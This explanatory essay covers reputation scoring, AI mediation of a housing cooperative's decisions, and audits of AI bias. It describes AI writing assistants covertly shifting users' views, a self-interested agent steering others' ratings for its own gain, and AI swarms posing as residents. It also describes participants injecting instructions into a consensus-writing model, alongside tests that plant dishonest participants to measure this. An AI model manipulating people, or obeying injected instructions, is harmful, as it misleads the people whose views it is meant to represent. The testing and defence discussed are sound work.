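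Conversation can reduce disagreement. In each conversation in Pires and colleagues' model, one randomly chosen person adopts another's opinions. A hundred such conversations among 100 people cut disagreement to 37 per cent of its original level. Graded scores can also reduce disagreement. Using them instead of the labels "good" and "bad" can stabilise cooperation when information is private and unreliable, according to *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*.

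The most direct way to give everyone the same view of members' reputations is for the operator to publish one list. Everyone then shares the list's mistakes too. If Viktor is wrongly listed as refusing favours, nobody has a different opinion that might lead them to help him. If members instead ask their own AI assistants, and these run on different models, reputations in the cooperative become private again.

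### Instructions that change the rule

Pires and colleagues also tested extra prompt instructions on a few of the models. Every tested model moved towards image scoring when told that its verdicts affect whether others help and that its goal is to maximise cooperation. All were less likely to approve of a refusal when asked whether the verdict clearly rewarded cooperation. Telling models to imagine themselves as the donor had different effects on different models, as did telling them to consider what would happen if everyone judged as they did. With the latter instruction, Llama 3.1 8B called donors bad in every situation, even when they had helped a good person.

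Instructions can therefore change the rule but may not improve it. A model told to maximise cooperation moved towards a rule with an index of 0.51, although two of the other rules do much better when reputations are shared. An operator that wants the model to use simple standing would do better to write out that rule, then test the model on a few dozen cases like Ines's with the names swapped.

These models are all old by now, and there is less evidence on newer ones. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a game in which three people decide whether to pay into a common pool. They first worked out which reputation rules keep cooperation stable in such groups. Under all of the most successful rules, players help when the other players all have good reputations and withhold help if one of them has a bad one.

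By default, both models judged much as image scoring would, approving of contributions and disapproving of refusals almost regardless of who was in the group. Pires and colleagues had found that newer versions of most model families moved towards simple standing. This result suggests that the trend did not continue, though the games differ. When the researchers explained that refusing can be justified, the models became more willing to approve of it if both other players had bad reputations, but they seldom approved if only one did. Wei and colleagues call the models "overly forgiving". That is a fault if the aim is to deter free-riders, but the game leaves out people who have other reasons to refuse, such as a neighbour who turns down every favour because they are ill or caring for someone.

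### Gossip among AI agents

In these tests, models judged imaginary people. Other researchers let AI agents judge each other and act on the results.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 agents running GPT-4o mini a system called RepuNet, which let them record opinions of each other, gossip, and choose whom to deal with again. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by cheating but both do better if neither does, the agents cooperated 93 per cent of the time with the system and 9 per cent without it. Cooperation was still 90 per cent without gossip, but it fell to 46 per cent when agents could gossip but not keep reputations.

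Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, ruled out direct reciprocity by never letting two agents meet twice. After each donation or refusal, the recipient sent everyone a message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Across eight models, donors helped 0 to 36 per cent of the time without these messages and 60 to 100 per cent with them. Two agents that never helped, but praised each other and slandered the rest, usually ended up worse off than the others. Cooperation dropped when the researchers replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, especially if the agents had not agreed on what the digits meant.

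Reputation increased cooperation much less in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on four games. On a scale where 0 means that everyone acts selfishly and 100 means that everyone cooperates, the agents scored 7 without any help. When they could see what their current partner had done in the last three rounds, they scored 32. When they could also see what that partner's earlier partners had done, they scored only 23, although a player needs this kind of information to tell a justified refusal to cooperate from a selfish one. With binding contracts, they scored 80.

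These results may be compatible, because Zhu and colleagues' agents read opinions about a donor, while Tewolde and colleagues' agents had to interpret a record. The difference is some evidence that a score is more useful with an explanation, at least to a language model.

How widely reputations spread also matters. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) trained simulated agents to gather apples that stop growing back if the agents pick them all. Spreading opinions among the agents led them to harvest more sustainably and attack each other less. However, Wu rewarded the agents directly for having a good reputation, which makes the result less surprising.

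It is doubtful how much of this applies to people. Researchers often tell agents to maximise their own points, and an agent that loses its good reputation loses only points, while a resident who loses hers still has to live among the same neighbours. Agents also gossip differently from people, according to Ren and colleagues, who found that about 90 per cent of the gossip they analysed was positive. Tewolde and colleagues' models cooperated less when they depended on reputation than when they met the same partner repeatedly, whereas the closest comparable experiment with people suggests the opposite.

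One finding that probably does apply to people is that those rated by a score will learn to manage it when it brings rewards. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), a self-interested agent joined a population that already had a reputation rule. From public observations alone, it learned whom to help and what ratings to give others, and it received 99 per cent of the payoff that full cooperation would have brought. Lin and colleagues describe its ratings as a way to steer other agents to its own advantage. A member of the cooperative could do the same by praising neighbours who are likely to return the praise.

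### Scores that platforms and governments keep

Real reputation systems are usually cruder than the rules in these games. Reddit's Reputation Filter, for example, draws on karma, a running total of votes. Such a total works rather like image scoring, because a downvote counts the same whether it comes from a fair critic or from someone the user has rightly rebuked. Companies such as Uber and Airbnb have customers and providers rate each other, and a simple average of those ratings would have the same flaw, since a host who evicts a guest for holding a party may get one star for it.

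Some scores affect users beyond the platform that produces them. Sesame Credit, which an affiliate of the Chinese company Alibaba has run since 2015, rates users partly on their purchases and social connections. Users with high scores can borrow more easily and look more trustworthy on Alibaba's shopping sites.

China's official social credit system, which people often confuse with Sesame Credit, is mainly a set of records, blacklists and lists of people and firms to reward. It does not give every citizen a single score, although some cities have tried their own points schemes. It was also not a product of advanced AI. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, by the German research institute MERICS, described it as the least digitised of the country's technology-driven surveillance projects, relying heavily on human investigations and decisions and excluding private technology companies. That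 description is five years old, and in March 2025 the Communist Party and China's State Council published 23 measures to bring the system under unified rules covering all types of entities.

Businesses that officials class as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds and tax incentives, as well as the right to offer securities, according to Interesse in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. Courts also list people and companies that ignore judgments against them, and restrict their luxury travel and expensive purchases until they pay, according to the consultancy ChoZan's *China's Social Credit System in 2025*. Enforcing court judgments is an aim most countries share. The greater danger is that officials stretch the word "credit" to cover any conduct they dislike. MERICS warned of arbitrary and disproportionate punishments.

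The European Union's AI Act has banned some social scoring since February 2025. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. It applies to companies as well as governments, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

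The Act does not ban reputation scores as such. If the cooperative's system held back a member's noticeboard posts because the member kept advertising there, it would be using conduct on the noticeboard to manage the noticeboard. If the cooperative used an AI score based on whether members took in parcels and latched the gate to decide who could rent a larger flat, it could well break the first condition. Suspending someone from the noticeboard for a year over one advertisement might break the second. A handwritten list of grudges kept by the committee would fall outside the Act, however unfair, because no AI system produced it.

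### What a fair score needs

A building of 100 people can probably manage without scores, since members can ask each other about Viktor. Scores are easier to justify on a platform with a million strangers. In either setting, the operator should first decide which reputation rule to use. Simple standing is a sensible default because it doesn't penalize justified refusals or kindness, though it may miss some free-riders.

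A system that marks members as good or bad should give its reasons for each mark. A neighbour who sees only "Ines: bad" learns almost nothing. If the entry adds that Ines refused to take in Viktor's parcel on 3 May, after he had refused to do the same for six neighbours, people can apply their own standards, and Ines can reply that she was at work. Recorded reasons also allow the operator to rerun a verdict with different names and see whether it changes.

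Members need a way to appeal to a person who can correct the record. Under most of these rules, correcting one entry isn't enough, because each verdict depends on the recipient's standing at the time. Suppose the committee finds that it confused Viktor with another resident and that he had been helping people all along. Under stern judging, everyone who lost their good standing for helping him should get it back. The members who refused him are a harder case, but they relied on the list, so the operator should not now mark them down for its own mistake.

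Marks should also expire. Under some of the reputation rules that Wei and colleagues studied, if too few people are in good standing, those in bad standing rarely get a chance to redeem themselves, and the group settles into a state where almost everyone is in bad standing and nobody helps. Wei and colleagues recommend giving people a reasonable chance to recover. They also found that this trap disappears if mistaken bad marks are not much more common than mistaken good ones, which is a reason to require firmer evidence before giving a bad mark.

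Even China's system lets companies apply for "credit repair", the removal of negative records. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, explains the procedure, which the planning agency updated with effect from April 2026. China Justice Observer reports the same agency's assurance that penalties will not be permanent. But the people who most need a second chance may be the least likely to apply, so it would be fairer for the cooperative's marks to lapse automatically, perhaps after six months without another complaint.

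Finally, the operator should set written limits on the use of each score before collecting any data. A record of who takes in parcels can help a member decide whose parcel to take in. It should not affect who may let a flat, how prominently the noticeboard shows a member's comments, or how much weight a mediator gives her opinion when drafting the rule on letting. The night workers would have some of the worst parcel scores in the building because they are asleep when the couriers come.

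## Testing who can steer the result

Suppose the cooperative's mediator produces a statement in favour of letting, and the thirty opponents suspect that somebody steered it. They might blame the company that trained the model or the committee that wrote its instructions. They might suspect their neighbours of exaggerating, or a letting agency of filling the consultation with invented residents. Each suspicion calls for a different test, and the operator can run most of them before anyone relies on the result.

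### When a model edits what people write

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether language models change the opinion a text expresses when editing it. They gave nine models people's posts and arguments on 13 contested topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, and told the models to keep each writer's voice and meaning. Trained classifiers then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis left out edits that reversed the writer's stance, since few users would post those.

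All the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. It also made posts more favourable to both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the effect may be a general tendency towards positive wording rather than a political bias. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way, so an operator can't assume that a second company's model will cancel out the first one's bias.

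A model's stated opinions are a poor guide to how it will edit other people's posts. Opinions and edits were only moderately correlated, at 0.41. On atheism, the models expressed a positive opinion when asked but tended to make posts more hostile to it.

### How a small nudge can grow

Each of these shifts is small, but people also respond to one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues extended a standard model of social influence to work out what happens then. Everyone has a starting opinion between 0 and 1, and repeatedly updates it:

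new opinion = s × starting opinion + (1 − s) × average of neighbours' opinions, as the AI presents them

Here *s* is stubbornness, the weight that people give to their starting opinion. The AI presents each opinion as a mixture of the real one and a point of its own:

presented opinion = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

The AI's fidelity, *m*, is how much of the real opinion survives. Its neutral point, *ν*, is the opinion that it would leave unchanged.

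Suppose the cooperative's members have an average opinion of 0.5 on letting, with a stubbornness of 0.2, and they use an AI with a fidelity of 0.9 and a neutral point of 0.7. The AI presents the average opinion as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52, a one-off bias of 0.02. After the first update, the members' real average is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.516. The AI then nudges these already nudged opinions, and the average rises to about 0.528. It eventually settles near 0.557. If everyone is equally stubborn and nobody has more influence overall than anyone else, the final shift is:

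one-off bias × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m)) = 0.02 × 0.8 / 0.28 ≈ 0.057

The group has therefore moved nearly three times as far as the AI moved any average post. But if the members' stubbornness were 0.6, the final shift would be about 0.013, less than the one-off bias.

An AI with a neutral point of 0.5 would leave this group's average unchanged but still pull everyone's posts towards the middle. A night worker's firm objection would look milder, and a test that checked only the average would not detect the change.

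Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, using the shifts they had measured in Gemma's edits. When the AI edited the posts of 60 per cent of users, average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the smaller side.

The network was real, but the users' opinions and reactions were simulated. Real people skip posts, read the news and argue with their families, so the figure of 8.9 is not a forecast, though it is a reason to take a small bias seriously.

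### One line in the instructions

An operator can also introduce bias through the instructions it gives the model. X's "Explain this post" feature uses its Grok model to add context to users' posts. X publishes the instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could rerun them on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed abortion rights. Grok produced 1,170 claims, and another language model judged which side each claim supported.

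When a post supported abortion rights, 35 per cent of Grok's claims agreed with the post and 10 per cent opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, more than half agreed with the post and only 4 per cent opposed it.

The researchers then removed each of the four guidelines in turn. One instructs Grok to remain objective and give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetically frank). Adding this guideline to the other three sharply increased the share of claims against abortion. Without it, neither the tendency to agree more with one side nor the tendency to contradict the other was statistically significant.

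This is good evidence that the guideline caused most of the bias, because the audit used the same posts with and without it. It doesn't show that X intended the bias. The posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, and the audit did not measure whether Grok's claims changed any reader's mind.

The same thing could happen in the cooperative without anyone noticing. If the chair told the mediator to "highlight opportunities for residents", the instruction would look harmless, but the mediator might then mention rental income in every draft and leave out sleep.

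### What experiments with people have found

Experiments with people have tested a related question, whether an opinionated writing assistant changes its user's mind. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. They gave some participants an assistant set up to argue for one side, which shifted both what those participants wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards.

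That assistant was from the GPT-3 generation, but newer experiments support the result. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool. Most did not realise that the tool had influenced them. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on the research, adds that the suggestions had more effect than a plain list of the same arguments and shifted the views even of people who did not accept the suggestions.

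*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People who write with an AI spend less time searching their memory for ideas and more time judging and developing the AI's ideas. A night worker who would have started by writing about her broken sleep might instead spend her time deciding whether she agrees with the AI's sentence about tourism.

An assistant can also misrepresent people without changing their minds. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a version for each writer, who could edit it until it reflected their view. Writers edited these versions only 23 per cent of the time and preferred them to their own paragraphs 63 per cent of the time.

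About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, but 3.7 points less angry. Tsirtsis and colleagues found opinions moving in one direction, whereas this effect moves the two sides apart. In the cooperative, hosts would seem more in favor of letting, and opponents more against it, than they are. The committee might then give up on a compromise that both would have accepted.

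In follow-up experiments, warning writers that AI might make them seem more extreme had no reliable effect on whether they edited or accepted its text. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the exaggeration. Having the model write several versions and using trained scoring models to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent position cut the exaggeration by 55 per cent, but the share of writers who preferred the AI's version fell from 59 to 49 per cent. Writers disliked seeming extreme but liked seeming confident and clear, and the same features of the text produced both impressions.

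The distortions also affected readers' behaviour. Readers trusted AI-assisted writers with more money in a game with real payments. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further towards the position they argued for than human paragraphs did. Paragraphs in which the AI had distorted the writer's image only slightly were no more persuasive than the originals.

Studies of people provide direct evidence that assistants shift writers' attitudes and readers' impressions, but the claim that these shifts build up across a whole network still depends on mathematics and simulation.

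### What EU law requires

Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the two main European laws that might apply and concluded that a model which tilts people's opinions while editing them is probably legal. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document their testing, but it is unclear whether they must test for such shifts. Providers of the largest models must also assess systemic risks, but opinion shifts caused by editing are unlikely to count as one.

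The Act has stricter rules for systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. A writing aid is intended for something else, even if it affects how people vote. The Act also requires labels on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but not if a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess risks to civic discourse and undergo independent audits. The researchers doubt that a court would treat biased editing as such a risk. A housing cooperative is also far too small for these duties to apply, so members who want their mediator tested for bias will have to require it in their own rules.

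### Participants who misreport their views

Members can try to steer a result themselves, and how they would do it depends on the counting rule.

| Rule | A lie that can pay |
|---|---|
| Highest total rating | Rate a rival draft lower than you really would |
| Highest minimum rating | Give a rival draft the lowest rating, which can sink it even if nobody else does |
| Borda count | Move a strong rival down your ranking, or a second choice that could win up it |
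| Schulze method | Move a second choice up, to change which majority in a cycle is weakest |

Rankings prevent voters from exaggerating their preferences, but voters can still lie about the order. *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) starts from a classic theorem that any reasonable voting method based on rankings will sometimes reward a voter for submitting a false one.

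In the cooperative's vote, for example, quiet hours won under the Schulze method after two members switched sides, because the chain of majorities through a ban, at 67, was stronger than the direct majority of 63 for unrestricted letting over quiet hours. Suppose that five of the thirty opponents, who really want a ban, put unrestricted letting first. The majority for a ban over unrestricted letting falls from 67 to 62, so the chain is now weaker than the direct majority, and unrestricted letting, the night workers' last choice, wins. The five campaigned against unrestricted letting, but they still prefer it to quiet hours, which they would have had to police.

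Lying can also backfire. Quiet hours narrowly led the cooperative's Borda count. If six of the 35 members who put unrestricted letting first had tried to defeat quiet hours by ranking it last, a ban, which they liked even less, would have won with 101 points.

A successful lie therefore depends on knowing roughly how others will vote. Holliday and colleagues measured how much a voter needs to know by training over 100,000 small neural networks to cheat in simulated elections with 5 to 21 voters. Each network voted as one person and received only partial information, such as which option would beat which head-to-head. The networks easily learned to exploit the Borda count. They gained least against Minimax, which picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the weakest majority in each cycle.

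The experiment did not test the Schulze method. Schulze's close relation to Split Cycle is only mildly reassuring, because Stable Voting, another close relative, was hard to manipulate with 11 voters and noticeably easier with 10. The experiment also had only one voter lying at a time, whereas neighbours can coordinate their votes.

### What remains untested in AI mediation

A mediator that reads opinions, such as the Habermas Machine, gives people another way to cheat. A host who would accept quiet hours might write that she will never accept any restriction. If the model then predicts that she would reject quiet hours, drafts that include them may lose the simulated election, and the other members will never get to vote for those drafts.

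Nobody knows how well this would work. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes ways to evaluate democratic processes that involve AI, notes that the machine relies on sincere input and that a very extreme opinion might have more influence than others. The later round of critiques could help, because members can object to a statement that favors one person's opinion.

In *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, the designers acknowledge that they assumed people would be sincere. They think some people might learn to manipulate the machine through repeated use, even without understanding how it works, and they call for deliberate attempts to break it. They also note that strategic voting is not always harmful, since it can sometimes encourage coalitions.

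If the operator keeps training the system on members' rankings, one lie could affect many later decisions. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets a standard for this situation, under which a training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. A weaker version allows a small gain. That may be enough for a building, where few people would bother to lie to get slightly better wording about bicycles.

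A participant can also write instructions to the model instead of an opinion for the group. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulated such participants, using questions and opinions from the 2023 British deliberation experiment. Ordinary language models asked to write a consensus statement were widely vulnerable to these instructions, especially when the group was almost evenly divided. Detecting the instructions, converting opinions into a structured form and training the model further substantially reduced the vulnerability.

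This defence judges a statement by whether it supports the majority's position. That works for detecting whether an attacker has reversed the result, but a model trained to pass this test might also give less space to the views of the ten night workers. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that better detection may lead to more sophisticated attacks.

### Outsiders posing as participants

Suppose the town council holds an open online consultation on short-stay letting. Of 400 residents who reply, 300 want restrictions. A letting agency then submits 600 fake replies against them, and recorded support for restrictions falls from 75 to 30 per cent. Officials could once have spotted such a campaign by its repeated wording, but a language model can give every invented resident a different street, job and way of writing.

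Fake participants can also harm people without mentioning them. With a slate of ten statements, the ten night workers are just enough to guarantee themselves representation. If one fake member joins, the threshold rises from 10 to 10.1 and the night workers lose that guarantee.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt by imitating human social behaviour. Besides inflating a count, such agents could stage an online discussion in which some raise a complaint, others agree with it, and a few pretend to be won over. Real members might then misjudge what their neighbours think, which on Bicchieri's account is how a norm starts or collapses.

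The political scientist David Altman imagines a national version, set in 2029, in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026). In his scenario, an AI drafts a citizens' initiative on mass deportation and organises the signature collection. Invented personas, including mothers, retired soldiers and unemployed workers, then argue for it in thousands of forums, and the initiative passes with 58 per cent of the vote. He presents this as an extension of real events, such as the use of AI personas in India's 2024 general election.

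The evidence that such campaigns are possible is much stronger than the evidence that they change results. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI*, a review of research from the first three years of widely available generative AI, concludes that the technology already supports several stages of influence campaigns and makes them easier to expand and harder to detect. But it stresses that the technology doesn't guarantee that a campaign will persuade anyone, and direct evidence of impact is limited. Treating Altman's 58 per cent as a prediction would be a mistake.

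Suspicion about fake respondents can do damage even if they persuade nobody. The policy paper *AI-driven disinformation* points out that people who know bots are present may lose confidence in a result. It also describes how bots adapt to detection, for example by posting only during normal waking hours and varying their wording. If the council can't show that its respondents are real, the losing side can claim they were fake.

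### Checking identity and drawing lots

Proof of personhood checks that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account in the same process, ideally without revealing who that person is. It would stop the letting agency from submitting 600 replies under invented names.

It would not stop the agency from paying 600 real people to submit its text, and it does not show that someone lives in the town or wrote their own opinion. A strict check also excludes people who lack the right documents or phone, who may include some of the residents the council most needs to hear from. In the cooperative, the committee only needs to check each account against the membership list.

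Random selection protects a process differently, because outsiders can't volunteer. If the council draws 100 people from its register of residents, the agency's invented people can't be picked unless they are on the register. Even if 1 per cent of the register were fake, a panel of 100 would include only one fake name on average, and someone would have to attend under that name.

Drawing lots doesn't guarantee that a small group is represented. If the cooperative chose ten of its 100 members at random, there would be a one-in-three chance of choosing no night workers. The committee could reserve a place for them, but only if it already knew that sleeping by day mattered. People who are chosen can also decline, which brings back some of the bias of a volunteer group.

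A consultation specialist argues in Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) that a random sample can't cover every interest in a diverse community, and that one person's insight is sometimes enough to settle an argument.

The council could combine the two methods by asking a random panel for its judgement while letting anyone submit reasons for the panel to consider. Six hundred copies of the agency's argument would then count as one. Somebody would still have to read them all, and a clever campaign might submit 600 different arguments instead.

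### Five tests for the cooperative

**Mirrored inputs** would show whether the mediator leans towards one side. The operator writes matching opinions for and against letting, equal in length and detail. It gives the mediator opinions from three supporters and two opponents, then from two supporters and three opponents. Readers who don't know which group produced which statement score each from 0 (a ban) to 1 (unrestricted letting). If the mediator treats both sides alike, the two scores should add up to about 1. Scores of 0.66 and 0.44 would average 0.55, a lean of 0.05 towards letting. The operator should repeat the test perhaps twenty times, because a model's answers vary, and should also check how far the mediator softened individual objections.

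This test suits questions on which both sides deserve equal treatment. If the sound meter has shown that guests are noisier than residents, a mediator that supported the opposite claim equally would pass the test but be wrong.

**Swapping stances** tests whether the mediator responds to who is speaking. The operator swaps the positions of a host who writes fluently and a night worker who writes short, awkward sentences, but keeps their names and writing styles the same. Suppose a request for quiet hours appears in 18 of the mediator's 20 statements when the host makes it, but in only 9 when the night worker does. The mediator is then giving weight to names or writing style when it should be weighing reasons. Changing only the name, and then only the style, would show which of them affects the result.

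**Planted participants** would show how much influence one or more dishonest people can have. On a private copy of the system, the operator adds an ordinary opponent of letting and records how far the statement moves. It then replaces that person first with someone who exaggerates, then with someone who tries to give the model instructions. If the honest opponent moves the statement by 0.03 and the exaggerator moves it by 0.10, exaggerating increases a participant's influence. The operator can also add plants until the result reverses, and can try to register a fake member to check the identity controls. These tests cover only the tricks that the testers thought of, so a system that passes may still be vulnerable to others.

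**Published prompts** would let members see what the operator has told the model to do. Members can also remove one instruction at a time and compare the results, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did with Grok. This could expose the chair's line about opportunities, but not a bias the model acquired in training. Publishing the prompt also helps attackers, so the operator should test planted participants again with testers who have read it.

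**An outside audit** would reveal whether the operator's account is true. The live system may run on different instructions from the published ones, and an operator could run twenty tests and report only the best five. The auditor should use the live system, with inputs that the operator hasn't seen, and publish every result. Altman recommends independent audits at the national level, but the cooperative could swap auditors with another cooperative across town. The auditor should repeat the tests whenever the operator changes the model, because the same instructions may produce a different bias in a new model.

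## Protecting independent judgement from conformity

A mediator could pass all five tests and still make the cooperative's judgement worse. If members repeat what they have read instead of saying what they think, a hundred answers may contain only a few independent opinions. Conformity means changing one's stated or actual view because of what others appear to think. An AI can cause it directly, by giving everyone the same answer, or indirectly, by telling members what their neighbours believe.

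### What copying costs a group

Condorcet, who described the cycle in majority voting, also showed in 1785 why a group's answer can be better than its members' answers. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a right answer, such as whether guests make more noise than residents. Suppose that each voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right and that their mistakes are independent, so that one voter's error makes nobody else's more likely. Three voters reach the right answer by majority if all three are right or exactly two are:

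0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

The majority is therefore right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and with 101 voters the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time.

If all 101 voters copy an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, the group is also right 70 per cent of the time, and a larger group of copiers would do no better. Most of the accuracy gained from independent voting is lost even when far fewer voters copy the AI.

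| Voters who copy the AI | Chance that the majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 94% |
| 20 | 80% |
| 30 | 71% |
| 101 | 70% |

A voter who copies the AI raises her own chance of being right from 60 to 70 per cent, so copying makes sense for her. It harms the group because everyone who copies the AI makes the same mistakes. When the AI is wrong and 30 people copy it, the other 71 must cast 51 correct votes for a majority, and on average they cast about 43. The group would do better to count the AI's answer as a single vote.

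Real voters are never fully independent, because they read the same news and talk to each other, and they tend to overlook this. Enríquez and colleagues describe correlation neglect, the tendency to treat sources with a common origin as independent, which makes people overconfident. A member who hears the same claim from thirty neighbours may not suspect that they all got it from one AI.

The theorem does not cover the decision to allow letting, which has no right answer apart from what members want and can accept. Independence still matters there, because if members vote for what they think everyone else wants, the result no longer shows what they want themselves.

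### Experiments on conformity

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines matched a fourth. Six to eight others answered aloud in the same room, and Asch had told them to give wrong answers on some trials. On those trials, the 123 real participants gave wrong answers 36.8 per cent of the time. A later analysis of 44 close replications put the average at 25 per cent.

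Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 participants in Bern, each seated among five actors. Participants made almost no mistakes when the actors were right, but gave wrong answers 33 per cent of the time when the actors were wrong. Paying them a Swiss franc for each correct answer reduced this to 25 per cent. The researchers also asked political questions. When the actors said that trade unions should have more power, 72 per cent of participants agreed, compared with 29 per cent when the actors said the opposite. Over five such questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points.

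The participants were students who answered fairly mild questions out loud among strangers. Franzen and Mader leave open whether friends would exert more pressure or be easier to disagree with. The design also cannot distinguish people who changed their minds from people who hid their real view. According to *A normative theory of luck*, people may go along with a crowd because they think others know better or because they feel uncomfortable standing out. A secret ballot helps with the discomfort but doesn't change the belief that others know better.

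In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) removed most of the discomfort. They put 144 students in isolated cubicles, in groups of 12, and paid them for accurate estimates of quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Students answered each question five times. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question.

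The students' first estimates of the number of murders were often far off, but their geometric mean was 174, close to the true number of 198. The ordinary average was 838 because a few students guessed enormous numbers, which have less influence on the geometric mean. Once students saw each other's estimates, the estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group's combined error did not fall significantly.

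A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three members guess how many noisy middays there were in three months, when the sound meter recorded 40. They say 10, 40 and 85, which average 45. After seeing each other's guesses, they say 30, 45 and 60, which also average 45. The result follows a general rule, with all quantities squared:

error of the group's average = average error of the members − diversity of their guesses

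In the first round, this is 975 − 950 = 25, and in the second, 175 − 150 = 25. The members' guesses have improved on average, but the group's guess has not, and anyone who sees only the second round will think the group knows more than it does.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) replied that in earlier work, people who received statistics or arguments from others became more accurate than people who received nothing. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* tries to reconcile the findings by looking at how the first guesses are spread. Shared mistakes are one clear danger. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, people who learn each other's guesses move towards the more common ones, so a biased crowd clusters more tightly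 around the wrong answer. A group is likely to cluster in the same way if many of its members have asked the same AI.

### Misjudging what the neighbours think

People in these experiments knew what the others had said, but in pluralistic ignorance people have to guess what others think, and most guess wrong, as the landlords did. The mistake can last a long time because everyone who stays silent appears to agree. *A normative theory of luck* describes a similar process in markets, where popular choices can reinforce themselves until they no longer reflect what people privately believe.

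An AI summary can correct the mistake. If it showed that 80 of the cooperative's members want daytime quiet, the night workers would learn that more members agree with them than they had thought.

A summary can also create the mistake. Suppose twelve members post about noise on the noticeboard, and nine of them are hosts who say it has never been a problem. The mediator writes, "Most residents who commented say noise is not a problem." This describes the posts accurately but is misleading about what residents as a whole think. The night workers conclude that nobody else minds the noise and stop posting, so the next summary draws on even fewer complaints. Summarising everyone's opinions would help, but models tend to under-represent unusual opinions even then.

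The evidence for correcting misperceptions comes mainly from national politics. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate how extreme their political opponents are. People who fear that the other side will abuse democratic rules may abandon those rules first, even if they value democracy. Correcting these fears increased support for democratic norms. It is less certain that the same correction would change how people behave in everyday settings, such as on a staircase.

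Accurate information about others also caused the convergence in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, so whether a system should show it depends on the question. The distribution of opinions shows what neighbours think of noise, but it is only a hint about how often the stairs are noisy, and seeing it makes members' own estimates of that somewhat less independent.

The mediator should report how many people gave each answer and how many did not reply. An average of 5 out of 10 could mean that everyone is indifferent, or that half the group is delighted and the other half furious.

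### When an AI gives its opinion

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two experiments on how much a single AI can influence people's beliefs. In one, GPT-4 debated people while knowing basic demographic facts about them, and was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4 per cent of the time. In the other, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

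The second result is encouraging, and if people changed their minds because they heard good evidence, that isn't conformity. But when everyone in a group talks to the same AI, even good persuasion makes their mistakes less independent. An AI that is right about the conspiracy theory but wrong about the lease would spread both views equally well.

Both experiments involved conversations with one AI. Several agents agreeing in a group chat could increase the pressure to conform. People tend to treat related sources as independent (correlation neglect), so they would probably count five agreeing agents as five opinions even if all five ran on one model. An operator that uses several agents should tell members when the agents share a model, and should not present their agreement as a vote.

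### Groups made of AI agents

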